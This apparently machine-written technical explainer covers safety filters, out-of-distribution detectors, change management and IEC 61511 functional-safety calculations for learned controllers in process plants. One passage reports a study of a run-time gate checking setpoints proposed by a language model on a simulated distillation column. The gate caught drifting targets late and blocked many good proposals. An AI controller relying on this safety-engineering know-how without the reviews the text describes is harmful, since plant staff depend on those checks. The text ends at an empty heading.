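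The filter depends on the pump as much as on the sensor. If the pump is worn and removes only 0.0114 m³/s at full speed, an inflow of 0.012 m³/s will carry the level past 2.9 m even with the filter running the pump at full speed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies limited equipment capacity as the main difficulty in general. It treats filters like this one as cases of a control barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region and must not fall too quickly. For the tank, the function is the gap. Such a function is easy to use once someone has it, but finding one that real valves and pumps can always satisfy is much harder because their range is limited.

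With several valves and several limits, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the allowed action closest to the requested one. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) give a formula for this action in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, so fast systems can do without a solver. For a column whose controller acts every few minutes, computing time is unlikely to be the problem.

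A filter can also make control worse while keeping it safe. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that adding a filter to a stable controller can make the system oscillate endlessly or settle in the wrong place. If a faulty network always requested the minimum pump flow during a long surge, the tank's level would rise slowly towards 2.9 m with the alarm on. The filter would keep the level safe, but an operator would still have to notice that the controller is broken.

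Electronic Design's *“Reinforcement Learning” Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), a trade-press overview without data, describes shields that also penalise the controller during training for each unsafe action it proposes. Without that penalty, a controller trained behind a shield gets little feedback that would teach it to stay away from the limits, and it may behave badly if someone later switches the shield off.

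### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A filter tests for known dangers, while out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike those in the training data, for which there is little reason to trust the network's output. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on humanoid robots, points out that controllers that look robust in simulation can enter such states with no sign of uncertainty and fail without warning.

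A basic detector measures how far a set of readings $x$ lies from the training average $\mu$, allowing for the way the readings normally vary together:

$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training data, and $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the tank's inflow and pump flow had a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are two standard deviations above average, $D$ is about 2, which is ordinary. If the inflow is two standard deviations above average and the pump flow is two below, $D$ is about 9, because the combination is very unusual even though each reading looks normal by itself.

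Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, use the Mahalanobis distance with a learned controller for a particle accelerator. A second neural network compresses each beam profile into a few numbers. When the distance is too large, the software switches from the learned controller to a slower method that needs no model of the beam. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a conventional optimiser takes over from a learned controller of an electricity network when the controller's uncertainty passes a threshold. The threshold comes from separate test states in which the controller did noticeably worse than a reference. This is a good idea because an unusual input matters only if the controller handles it badly.

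False alarms are the practical difficulty. A controller that makes a decision every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, so a detector that wrongly flags one normal state in a thousand raises nearly nine false alarms daily. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the detector, while missed detections let dangerous operation continue. The paper's more elaborate detector, which compared how likely each change of state was forwards and in reverse, had no demonstrable advantage over looking at the forward direction alone.

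A check for unfamiliar inputs will always miss some faults. If a level transmitter sticks at 2.0 m, the most common reading in the training data, its signal looks normal. A network trained with a bad reward can also choose badly in states it has seen thousands of times. Detection is useful for calling an engineer or handing over to a fallback, but it cannot replace a filter or a trip.

### A safety gate on a simulated column

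In the most detailed recent test of a run-time check in process control, the check supervised a language model rather than a learned control law. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, let the model choose purity targets for a simulated 40-stage distillation column every five minutes. Conventional controllers handled the rest of the control. A gate copied the column's current state, simulated 30 minutes under the proposed targets, and compared the result with nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuators. If the simulation broke a limit, the gate blocked the proposal and kept the last accepted targets.

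The gate reduced the worst errors. In one difficult condition, after a 20% rise in feed, the language model sometimes used the drifting purity as its new target. The gate cut the median accumulated error there from 6.4 to 0.5, close to the roughly 0.4 typical of MPC across the wider benchmark.

But the gate stopped the drift late. Each early proposal was only slightly worse than the one before, and its 30-minute simulation broke no limit, so the gate accepted it. When the gate finally blocked a proposal, the target it fell back on had already drifted. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to specification within the hour. Adding one clarifying instruction to the language model's prompt worked better, reducing drifting runs from six in ten to none. The tank filter's proof covers every sequence of commands, so the level cannot drift past its limits in this way. The filter would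 still miss a slow decline in anything it has no limit for, such as product quality.

Most of the gate's interventions had a different cause. The target for the top product was 99% purity, and the gate's upper limit was also exactly 99%. After several disturbances the conventional controllers settled a few hundredths of a percentage point or less above the target, which was enough to fail the check. This accounted for 534 of the 590 blocks. The 590 had these consequences:

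| What happened after the block | Blocks |
|---|---|
| The specification replaced a different target | 318 |
| The specification replaced itself | 221 |
| The run ended, because there was no earlier target to fall back on | 51 |

The 318 corrections were useful because the language model's targets were worse than the specification, but most of them happened because the gate rejected nearly every proposal, including good ones. At one operating point where the ungated model behaved well, all 50 runs ended at the first decision. Rosenthal's preferred remedy is to move the target slightly inside the limit. Any engineer who compared the two numbers beforehand could have done this.

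The same gate could check setpoints proposed by a learned controller, because it needs only the proposal and a model of the plant. The results would probably be worse on a real column, because the gate's model in the benchmark was a copy of the simulated column. Its only modelling error was assuming that the feed would stay constant.

### A safety monitor on a production line

In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested learned controllers on real equipment, though in robotics. Their robot inserted and soldered cables on an electric-motor production line in a factory owned by their employer, the robot maker Neuromeka. It worked without a fence, next to people who came to load parts.

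A laser scanner measured the surroundings, and a neural network estimated ten times a second which parts of the space contained an obstacle. The robot slowed to 70% of its normal speed if something entered an outer zone and stopped if something entered the inner one. It produced 108 motors in just over five hours, and 322 of 324 insertion-and-soldering operations succeeded.

The study gives a rare measurement of how much safety precautions slow production. Using recordings from the production of ten motors, Kim and colleagues estimated that their monitor added 9% to production time. A simpler rule, which stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 m of the table, added 23%. They compared only lost time, not how often either method would miss a person. The monitor is itself a neural network, so using it instead of the simple rule saves time but gives reviewers a second network to examine.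 Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

The two failed operations came from another automatic check, the success detector. A cable caught on the edge of its hole, snapped in, and vibrated. It looked fully inserted for a moment, so the detector ended the task, and the cable later came loose. Operators found both faults during routine quality control. The team then required the success signal to last half a second. They also added fault detectors, but the one for soldering caught only 78% of cases in a stress test, so people still inspect the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes.

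### Who checks the filter

With a filter, people have to get the limits, the plant model and the sensors right, but they don't need to approve each pump flow. This is an improvement for the tank, because the filter uses only three constants ($\alpha$, $A$ and $h_{\max}$) and two measurements, while the network has 2,851 parameters that nobody can interpret.

The process engineer should choose the constants and confirm that the pump can deliver what the filter may request. An instrument technician can compare the level transmitter with a second gauge. The integrator has to show that the filter comes after the network and that no command can bypass it. A simple simulator test is to replace the network with a program that always requests the minimum pump flow. If the filter is correct, the level still stays below 2.9 m. Repeating the test with a biased sensor and a worn pump shows how much error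 the design tolerates.

Checks that look objective still depend on engineering judgement. The checks in *ADMITBench*, a framework for testing language-model advice offline, are repeatable, but Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) note that people wrote the engineering judgements in them and that these judgements need review. If a filter's designer makes a mistake, the filter will repeat it consistently.

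The operators' display should also show when the filter intervenes, because the filter can otherwise hide a failing controller. The process engineer should read the log of interventions. A sudden increase may mean that the controller has met new conditions, a sensor's readings have shifted, or a limit is set wrongly. The filter cannot replace the trip, because standards require the trip to be independent and the filter normally shares its sensors with the controller.

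### How cautious should the filter be?

The constant $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. With the pump able to gain 0.004 m³/s in a minute, the choices for the tank look like this:

| $\alpha$ (per second) | Level at which the filter starts to cut a net inflow of 0.004 m³/s | Fastest pump speed-up needed (m³/s per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 m | 0.00024 |
| 0.002 | 1.9 m | 0.00048 |
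| 0.005 | 2.5 m | 0.0012 |
| 0.02 | 2.8 m | 0.0048 |

The setting in the last row is unsafe because the pump cannot speed up fast enough. The setting in the first row is very safe, but it restricts large surges at almost any level, so the tank passes them to the next unit instead of absorbing them. Even with the value used above, 0.002, the check begins to act below the normal level of 2.0 m. A value of 0.005 would let the controller run without intervention for longer and still require less than a third of the pump's maximum rate of increase. It looks like the better choice here, unless the pump often responds slowly.

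The most cautious filter setting, which some engineers would prefer on principle, makes sense when the plant has no backup protection. A plant with a working independent trip can instead compare the production lost to the filter with the production lost to unnecessary trips. Suppose a filter reduces output by 1% all year, or 3.65 days of production, and an unnecessary trip loses one day. The filter then has to prevent about four trips a year to make up for the lost production, before counting the safety benefit of placing fewer demands on the trip.

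An over-cautious filter can also reduce safety. If it interferes every few minutes for no visible reason, operators will stop paying attention to it, or ask for a bypass switch and leave it on. The plant then loses both the performance of the learned controller and the protection of the filter. Before connecting the filter's output, an engineer can run it for a few weeks and record what it would have changed, to see how often it would interfere with good control.

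## Who approves a retrained controller or a changed plant?

An approval covers one control law on one plant, in the condition the plant was in during testing. The plant keeps changing afterwards, even if the controller is frozen. In the cooling plants that Google and Trane controlled, Luo and colleagues saw chillers lose capacity over months to years as scale and dirt built up on their heat exchangers, then recover at once after a cleaning. Temperature readings also drifted, then jumped when a technician recalibrated the sensors.

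Even good maintenance can invalidate a control law. One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45°F. The controller had learned that setting the chiller to 47°F still produced 45°F in the pipe. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water at 47°F, which is over the limit.

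*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) notes that conventional controllers also need regular maintenance and sometimes a new process model. But the integral term of a PID loop removes a steady offset automatically, and an engineer who retunes the loop changes three numbers, while retraining a network can change all of its weights.

Some changes do no harm. Yoshiro Sakura, production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said in a talk reported by Control Global that the Yokkaichi controller coped with daily changes in feed composition. The controller was also used unchanged after a maintenance shutdown. In the joint release from Yokogawa (2023), a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which helped develop the algorithm, cites this as a sign of robustness. It suggests that the modifications made during that shutdown were harmless, but later ones may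 not be.

### Noticing drift

Four measures can show that a controller and its plant are growing apart:

| Measure | What a rise may mean | What can mislead | Who should watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (simulated minus measured level) | The plant no longer matches the training simulator | A faulty sensor has the same effect | Process engineer and vendor |
| Operator overrides per week | The controller makes moves that operators distrust | The count also stays low when operators stop paying attention | Shift supervisor |
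| Filter interventions per day | The controller pushes against its limits more often | A week with more surges raises the count too | Process engineer |
| Energy per tonne of product | Control or equipment has become less efficient | Weather, load and product mix also matter | Process engineer |

A simple alarm on any of these measures often comes late. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (de Menezes Rebello, 2026) proposes an earlier trigger for this gas-separation process, which runs in cycles. The method adds up the unfavourable deviations from cycle to cycle and retrains when the total reaches a threshold. Waiting for a broken limit would leave the plant off specification while it collected the retraining data.

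An engineer could apply the same idea to the example tank by comparing the pump flow that the network requests with the flow the pump delivers. Let $d_n$ be the excess on day $n$, in percent, and $k$ an allowance for ordinary noise. The running total is

$$I_n=\max\big(0,\ I_{n-1}+d_n-k\big).$$

Suppose pump wear raises the excess by one percentage point every 30 days. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 10, the total triggers a warning on day 39, when the excess is 1.3%. An alarm set at 5% would sound on day 150.

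The warning does not indicate whether to retrain the controller or repair the pump. A network retrained on a pump that delivers 5% too little learns to command 5% more. When maintenance later fits a new pump, the level settles about 5 cm too low, and the controller needs retraining again. Repair is usually better if the fault is cheap to fix.

Someone also needs the authority to act on the numbers. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant owners to set thresholds for returning control to a system without AI. The vendor may see the trend first. During the Yokkaichi project, for example, Yokogawa staff commented daily on plant data. But the process engineer should decide when to take the controller out of service, because the plant bears the consequences.

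### Are new weights a replacement in kind?

Hazardous plants already have a procedure for approving alterations, called management of change. US law requires it for processes that hold listed chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or of most flammable liquids. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR, 29 CFR 1910.119) requires the employer to address several points before any change to process chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. These are the change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes to operating procedures, how long it will last, and who must authorise it.

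The rule exempts a replacement in kind, which it defines as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn valve for the same model qualifies. A vendor could argue that new weights (the network's parameters) also qualify, because the network's size, inputs, outputs and purpose are unchanged.

Whether a retrained controller counts as a replacement in kind depends on what the specification contains. A valve's specification largely fixes what the valve does, but one that lists only a network's size and output range doesn't determine how the network responds to its inputs. Two sets of weights could both meet that specification even if one opened a tank's outlet when the level rose and the other closed it. Copying the approved file to a replacement computer is therefore a replacement in kind, but installing a retrained file is not. This is an interpretation, because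 the rule does not mention weights, but guidance from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, supports it. A non-mandatory appendix lists "computer program revisions" among equipment changes.

OSHA lets operators adjust a process freely within its established limits, but that freedom doesn't cover rewriting the program that operates the process. New weights therefore need review even if they stay within the same limits, though the review could be short. For a minor, well-understood change, OSHA considers a checklist reviewed by an authorised person sufficient. A complex or significant change may need a hazard evaluation and approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. New weights that only set a level target between 1.8 and 2.2 m might need just the checklist, while weights that set the pump flow directly should get the full review, at least the first time.

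The procedure should also require a check of the learned controller when the plant changes. OSHA counts new raw materials, catalysts and production rates as changes, so the form for each could include a question about whether the controller has been trained on the new conditions.

### Reviewing one new set of weights

Suppose that the unit upstream of the tank now changes its flow every 500 seconds instead of every 1,000, and the vendor has retrained the network to match. A full review could go like this:

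| Step | What happens for the tank | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The form names the new file, the training data and the reason for the change | Process engineer, with the vendor |
| Hazard review | The team asks whether the pump limits, filter or trip must change | Operations, maintenance and safety staff |
| Regression tests | The old and new networks face the same simulated surges, sensor faults and past incidents | Vendor runs them; process engineer sets the pass marks |
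| Shadow period | For two weeks the new network receives live readings, but its outputs go only to a log | Process engineer |
| Sign-off | A named manager authorises this file for this tank | Plant management |
| Rollback plan | The integrator practises the switch back to the old controller | Integrator and operators |
| Briefing | Operators learn what will look different, such as quicker pump changes | Shift supervisors, before the switch |

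The hazard review can be short if the original one assumed that the network might send any command the interface accepts. New weights cannot send a command that the original review didn't cover, so the team only has to check that the interface is unchanged. This saves a lot of work when retraining is frequent. The American rule requires a plant to revalidate its hazard analysis at least every five years, and a controller retrained every three months would go through 20 versions in that time. *DeepThermal* (2021), which advises the operators of coal-fired power units, is designed to allow retraining every few months. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) reports that four large Chinese plants have used it.

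Regression tests need a pass mark for each case as well as an average. Luo and colleagues combined their checks on single settings, which covered a few dozen relationships, into one score and used it as the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. If there are 40 relationships, and the error falls by 0.01 in 39 of them but rises by 0.3 in the last, the average error still falls slightly, although the new model may now be dangerously wrong about one piece of equipment.

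In two weeks of shadow running, the tank's new network makes about 121,000 decisions. That is too many to read, but the engineer can sort them by how far they differ from the old network's and study the largest disagreements. Because the level responds to the old controller during the test, the log won't show any slow oscillation the new one would cause. The process engineer therefore needs to pay extra attention during the first days in closed loop.

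A rollback plan can go out of date too. Staff at Yokkaichi told Yokogawa that if a new model they were building did not work, they could go straight back to the current one. That is sensible as long as the column stays the same. If the plant retrained the controller because of new equipment, nobody has tested the old weights on that equipment, and the safer fallback is conventional or manual control.

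The rule also requires the employer to inform and train affected staff before the changed process starts up. If the change is big enough to alter the plant's process safety information, such as a safe upper level, the rule also requires a pre-startup safety review. OSHA warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent, so a trial of new weights should have an end date.

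### Controllers that keep learning

A controller that learns while it runs could adapt to a worn pump without waiting for a review. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether this is acceptable. *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark* (2017) considers applications where such learning is too dangerous because it requires trying out actions on the plant. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) suggests training in simulation first, then on the real plant to correct for the simulator's errors. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a similar approach, but its case study uses a model of a stirred-tank reactor rather than a real one.

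A plant can approve a controller's future changes in advance only to the extent that those changes are limited. Suppose the tank's controller learns only one number, the extra pump flow $K$ for each metre of level error. If it makes a decision every ten seconds and the tank's cross-section is 2 m², each decision multiplies the error by $1-5K$. If ordinary code keeps $K$ between 0.005 and 0.02, this multiplier stays between 0.90 and 0.975. The error then shrinks at every step even if $K$ changes each time, so one review covers every value of $K$ the controller could learn.

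No such calculation is practical for a network with 2,851 parameters that can all change. The engineer can limit its actions instead, by running the last approved network alongside the learning one and restricting the difference between them:

$$q_{\text{out}}=\pi_{\text{approved}}+\operatorname{clip}\big(\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{approved}},\,-\delta,\,\delta\big).$$

Here "clip" limits the size of the difference to $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.0005 m³/s and the approved network adds 0.001 m³/s for every 0.1 m of error, the level stays within 5 cm of where the approved network alone would have kept it, whatever the new one has learned. The software must always compare the new network with the version that people approved. If it replaced that version with the latest one every night, the deviation could grow by 5 cm a day, reaching about 1.5 m after a month.

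A plant can also approve how often updates happen, how much the controller may experiment, and what makes learning stop, but not the future control law, which depends on data that does not exist yet and may be wrong. The cooling controller that called for 47°F had learned to rely on the sensor on the supply pipe. If that sensor had been the faulty one, the controller would have learned to break the real limit while the screen showed 45°F.

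That controller, which was retrained daily, is also the closest documented case of learning on a live plant. About 5% of its decisions, or roughly 14 a day, were experiments, which had to stay within the same fixed limits as its other actions. The controller did not change between updates, so this was closer to frequent replacement than to continuous learning. The evidence comes only from the two trials. There appears to be no published account of a process plant controller that keeps learning in routine production.

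Vendors' marketing suggests otherwise. Imubit, which sells learned controllers to process plants, describes its technology as a layer that "never stops learning" and claims that it improves every hour it runs. The same page explains that training takes place offline on a model of the plant, and that engineers approve a candidate controller before it enters advisory mode. It names no plant and does not say who approves later updates. Both descriptions could be true if Imubit regularly retrains offline and installs the result, but then every installation is a new set of weights that needs approval. A buyer should ask for a dated list of past updates at an existing customer, with the name of the person who approved each one. (EU machinery law has its own term for the continuous kind, "self-evolving behaviour".)

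### When the vendor holds the model

Yokogawa modified the controller at Yokkaichi for the version that started in April 2022, using the plant's data analyses and observations of the controller's behaviour. This division of labour is natural, but the plant then depends on the vendor for retraining. The American rule makes the employer responsible for management of change, so a vendor's test certificate can support the plant's approval but cannot replace it.

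A plant can do a useful review without seeing the weights. It can keep its own test cases, including past upsets, and withhold some from the vendor so that the new network cannot have trained on them. It can also run the shadow period itself. Before installation, the integrator can check that the file's digital fingerprint matches that of the tested version. None of these checks help if the model runs on the vendor's cloud service and the vendor can change it overnight.

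The contract therefore matters as much as the tests. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend asking whether the system can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor, and giving the operator control over when to disable AI features. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can act inappropriately, which would help a plant learn about a fault first seen at another customer's site. A plant would be wise to add a ban on updates without its written approval, and a right to keep the old versions, the training data and the simulator. If the vendor goes out of business, a plant without the data and the simulator can keep running its frozen controller only until the process drifts too far. It will then have to go back to conventional control or start again with someone else.

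## How do functional safety standards treat a learned controller?

The American rule on management of change covers a whole hazardous process, including its controller. The international standards for trips and other automatic protection cover only safety functions, which bring the plant to a safe state, or keep it in one, when a specific dangerous event threatens. On the example tank, the trip at 3.0 m is a safety function but the network that holds the level near 2.0 m is not, so an independent assessor can approve the tank's protection without examining the network.

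The two main standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 is the general standard, and other industries derive their own from it. *Functional safety* (IEC 61511-1, 2016) adapts it to the process industry. IEC 61511-1 sets requirements for a safety instrumented system (SIS) from specification to maintenance, and for every device in it from the sensor to the final valve. It covers other kinds of protection only where they affect how reliable the SIS has to be.

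### How ordinary control comes into scope

Ordinary control matters to these standards mainly because its dangerous failures put demands on the trip. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lets a plant keep a control system outside the safety rules on four conditions:

- The plant supports the failure rate it claims with operating experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data.
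- It claims no fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour.
- It works out all the dangerous failures it can reasonably foresee.
- It keeps the control system independent of the protection.

None of these conditions requires an independent person to examine the control law. The worst-case assumption from the hazard review covers every bad command that could reach the pump, so it offers a way around the third condition, which looks impossible for a neural network to meet.

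That assumption covers how severe a failure could be, but not how often one will happen. The first condition is therefore the difficult one for a learned controller to meet. A new controller has little operating experience, engineers have no accepted way to calculate the reliability of a set of weights, and the industry databases describe conventional equipment. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a forum post, lists the same three sources of evidence and adds that a control system should prevent or verify operator commands that might put a demand on the protection. Such commands from a learned controller should be prevented or verified at least as strictly.

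A plant can also bring ordinary control into the scope of IEC 61511 by counting it as a layer of protection. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, gives the example in its podcast of a fired heater with a control function that maintains a minimum fire. The standard allows a plant to assume that such a function reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. To claim a larger reduction, the plant would have to build the function to the standard's rules for safety systems. The same would apply to a learned controller that the plant relied on to prevent an accident.

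### Which edition is in force

An engineer who looks for the process standard today will find an "IEC 61511:2026" series on sale. It is a discounted pack of existing parts. According to the listing from IEC (2026), it contains the following editions:

| Part | Edition | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2018 | Technical report that introduces the series |
| 1 | 2016, amended in 2017 | The requirements |
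| 2 | 2016 | Guidance on applying part 1 |
| 3 | 2016 | Guidance on choosing a safety integrity level (SIL) |
| 4 | 2020 | Technical report on the changes since the first edition |

According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *New IEC 61511 requirements*, only part 1 of the standard is compulsory for a plant that claims to follow it. The 2016 edition added a requirement for management of change and expanded the rules on ordinary control as a layer of protection. That edition predates the closed-loop projects at Google, Yokkaichi and Fadhili, so its committee could not draw on their results.

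### How demands determine the trip

The usual way to decide how reliable a trip must be is layer-of-protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of the initial failure by the chance that each independent layer fails. Suppose the example tank is closed and holds a flammable liquid, so that overfilling could rupture it. Ordinary control fails dangerously once in ten years, the relief valve fails 1 time in 100, and the company tolerates 0.000005 ruptures a year, or one in 200,000 years. If $p$ is the chance that the trip fails when needed, then

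$$0.1\times p\times 0.01\le 0.000005,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le 0.005.$$

For a trip that has to act no more than once a year, SIL 1 means a chance of failure between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level divides these numbers by ten. The tank therefore needs a SIL 2 trip.

If a learned controller replaces the old one and drives the tank to its trip level once a year, the trip's probability of failing when needed must be no more than 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

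The extra level can require new equipment. Suppose the chain of sensor, logic and valve fails unnoticed at an average rate of 0.01 a year, and a technician tests it every year. A failure then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that the trip is not working at any given moment is about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is just low enough for the old controller. Testing every five weeks would reduce this to 0.0005, but IEC 61511 normally requires a SIL 3 function to keep working after one hardware fault, so the plant would still need a second chain.

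Two chains don't multiply their reliabilities as neatly as one might hope. One event, such as a technician's calibration error, can disable both. Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511* gives the current definition of these common cause failures: they happen at the same time to different devices because of one event, without one failure causing the other. If $\beta$ is the share of failures that hit both chains, $\lambda$ the failure rate of each chain and $T$ the time between tests, then

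$$p\approx\frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3}+\frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

With yearly tests and a 5% share, this gives 0.00028, which meets the tank's target. With a 10% share, it gives 0.00053, which narrowly misses the target even though every component is duplicated.

If the learned controller caused ten demands a year, the first formula would call for 0.00005, or SIL 4. But the formula no longer applies, because the next demand would probably arrive before the next test. Every undetected failure of the trip would soon leave the tank with only its relief valve. Above one demand a year, the standards therefore grade the trip by its dangerous failures per hour. The tank can tolerate 0.0005 of these a year, or about 0.00000006 per hour, which is SIL 3 again. (Ten unplanned shutdowns a year would be a good reason to remove the controller in any case.)

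### When the operator counts as a layer

The plant may be able to avoid the second chain by counting the operator's response to the alarm. With the customary assumption that the response fails one time in ten, the requirements become:

| Demands from control | Operator's response counted? | Highest permitted chance that the trip fails | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | No | 0.005 | SIL 2 |
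| 0.1 a year | Yes | 0.05 | SIL 1 |
| 1 a year | No | 0.0005 | SIL 3 |
| 1 a year | Yes | 0.005 | SIL 2 |

Counting the operator's response as a safeguard exactly cancels the effect of a controller that fails ten times as often, so a project team under pressure will be tempted to do it. This is legitimate only if the operator has enough time, a clear instruction, regular training and a way to stop the rise that doesn't depend on the failed equipment. The operator of the original tank has too little time for the response to count, but the response could count on the slower 60 m² tank.

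The alarm also has to be independent of the failure, so it cannot rely on the transmitter or computer that has failed. IEC 61511 lets a plant count on its ordinary control system at most twice in one sequence of events, and an initial failure in that system counts as one of the two. That leaves room for one alarm or other control function, which must be separate enough to survive the initial failure. Kenexis warns that "DCS hot standby is not redundancy" in this sense. A standby computer with a copy of the same network would send the same bad command.

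This limit affects the safety filter too. Suppose that, of the one demand a year, 0.1 comes from failed sensors and pumps and 0.9 from bad decisions by the network. A filter on a separate controller gets credit for stopping nine out of ten of the bad decisions but none of the equipment failures. Demands on the trip fall to

$$0.9\times 0.1+0.1=0.19$$

a year, and the permitted chance of failure rises to 0.0026, which is SIL 2. The plant has then used its remaining place for bad decisions by the network, and cannot also count the operator's alarm on the same control system. A strict assessor might refuse the filter any credit because it shares a transmitter with the network. The better argument is that the transmitter is working normally when the network makes a bad decision, so sharing it does no harm in that case.

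A learned controller can also weaken the protection even if it fails no more often than the controllers it replaces. Consider a reactor with one loop for heating and a separate loop for cooling. If the heating loop sticks at full power once in ten years, the cooling loop responds, and the plant may assume that this prevents nine out of ten accidents. With the same relief valve and target as before, the reactor needs only a SIL 1 trip. If one network controls both valves, a single bad output can raise the heating and cut the cooling together. The cooling then no longer counts as a separate layer of protection, so the reactor needs a SIL 2 trip even if the network fails no more than once in ten years. The staff at Yokkaichi saw an advantage in moving two valves at once, but a hazard review there would have had to check for the same loss of independence.

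### The lowest failure rate a plant may claim

A vendor can't solve the problem just by claiming that its controller almost never fails, because IEC 61511 limits the claimed rate for an ordinary control system to no lower than the same 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, or 0.088 a year. The 0.1 a year in the tank's calculation is therefore close to the best figure available for any such system. Kenexis calls the clause that sets this limit, 8.2.2, probably "the most argued-over sentence in IEC 61511". A plant that claims a lower rate has in effect declared its controller a SIL 1 safety system, and has to design, document and assess it as one.

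A learned controller should not automatically be assigned even the 0.1 failures a year. It keeps the sensors, valves and computers of the conventional loop, which still fail as before, and the network can add failures by making bad decisions. The engineer therefore has to add an allowance for the network, and there is little evidence to justify a small one. By the 3/T calculation used for the trial runs, four years without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to 0.75 failures a year. If the tank's controller had that record and the engineer used this upper limit, the trip would have to fail no more than 0.0007 of the time, which is SIL 3. Showing by experience alone that the network adds less than 0.1 failures a year would take 30 years without a failure.

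This is a conservative way to choose the number, because engineers normally work with typical rates rather than upper limits, and the true rate may be far below 0.75. The network may also replace something worse. If operators who adjusted the valves by hand caused a demand every year, the old analysis should already have allowed for that, and the trip will be adequate as long as the network does no worse. The analysis should still list the allowance for the network on a separate line, with the evidence beside it, so that it can be compared with operating experience later. If that line is missing, the project team has probably copied the figure for a PID loop.

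### Five assessments

The independent check in these standards is the functional safety assessment of the SIS, which IEC 61511-1 places at five stages. None of them is about the controller, but each coincides with something the assessor could usefully ask about one:

| Stage | When it takes place | Matching point in the controller's life | Useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the hazard analysis and the specification of the SIS | Choice of objective and limits | How many demands a year did the team expect from the network? |
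| 2 | After the design of the SIS | Simulator and hardware tests | Does the trip share a sensor, valve or computer with the network? |
| 3 | After installation and validation, before the hazard is present | Before the first closed-loop run | Did the trip work while the network sent the worst commands? |
| 4 | After some experience of operation and maintenance | Routine running | How many demands has the network caused? |
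| 5 | After a modification of the SIS, and before its removal | Retraining, if the trip changes too | Do the new weights alter the assumptions behind the trip? |

The assessment stages follow the life of the SIS, which leaves a gap when a plant adds a learned controller to old equipment. The tank's trip may have passed its first three assessments 20 years ago, when a PID loop ran the pump. Neither installing the network nor retraining it modifies the trip, so neither triggers stage 5. Unless the plant's management-of-change process requires a new review of the hazard analysis, the first assessor to hear about the network may be the one at stage 4.

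IEC 61511 does help that assessor, because it requires the plant to compare the actual demands on each safety function with the number assumed in the analysis, but the comparison is slow. Suppose the analysis assumed one demand every ten years, and the network causes one a year. At the assumed rate, a trip in the first year would have had a 10% chance of happening, so the plant might call it bad luck. Two trips in two years would have had a chance below 2%, and should lead to a new analysis. Two trips take two years on average, and during that time the expected frequency of ruptures is ten times what the company tolerates. Counting how often the level passes 2.6 m would give an earlier warning, because the alarm at that level sounds more often than the trip acts.

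### How independent the assessor must be

For the first three stages, IEC 61511 requires at least one senior, competent person on the assessment team who did not belong to the project's design team. For the last two, that person must come from outside the operation and maintenance of the SIS. The general standard, IEC 61508, asks for more as the stakes rise. For the design of a safety system, its 2010 edition sets these minimums:

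| Level of the safety function | Who may assess it |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

The learned controller affects this table indirectly. If the demands it places on the tank's trip raise the trip from SIL 2 to SIL 3, a colleague from another project is no longer independent enough under IEC 61508, and the assessor must come from at least a separate department. That assessor would still examine the trip, while the controller would keep the same reviewers as before. At Yokkaichi, the vendor and the plant's owner reviewed the controller. Nothing published suggests that they broke a functional safety standard by assessing it themselves.

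An assessor can still examine the network through its failure rate. The trip's specification depends on that rate, so the assessor can reasonably ask for the evidence behind it: trial logs, response plots, results with the worst simulated upsets and the record of filter interventions. An assessor who accepts a rate of 0.1 failures a year for a network without seeing any of this has not checked the number used to choose the trip. A good assessor would probably ask, but the standards leave the extent of the checking to the assessor's judgement.

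### When the network is part of the safety function

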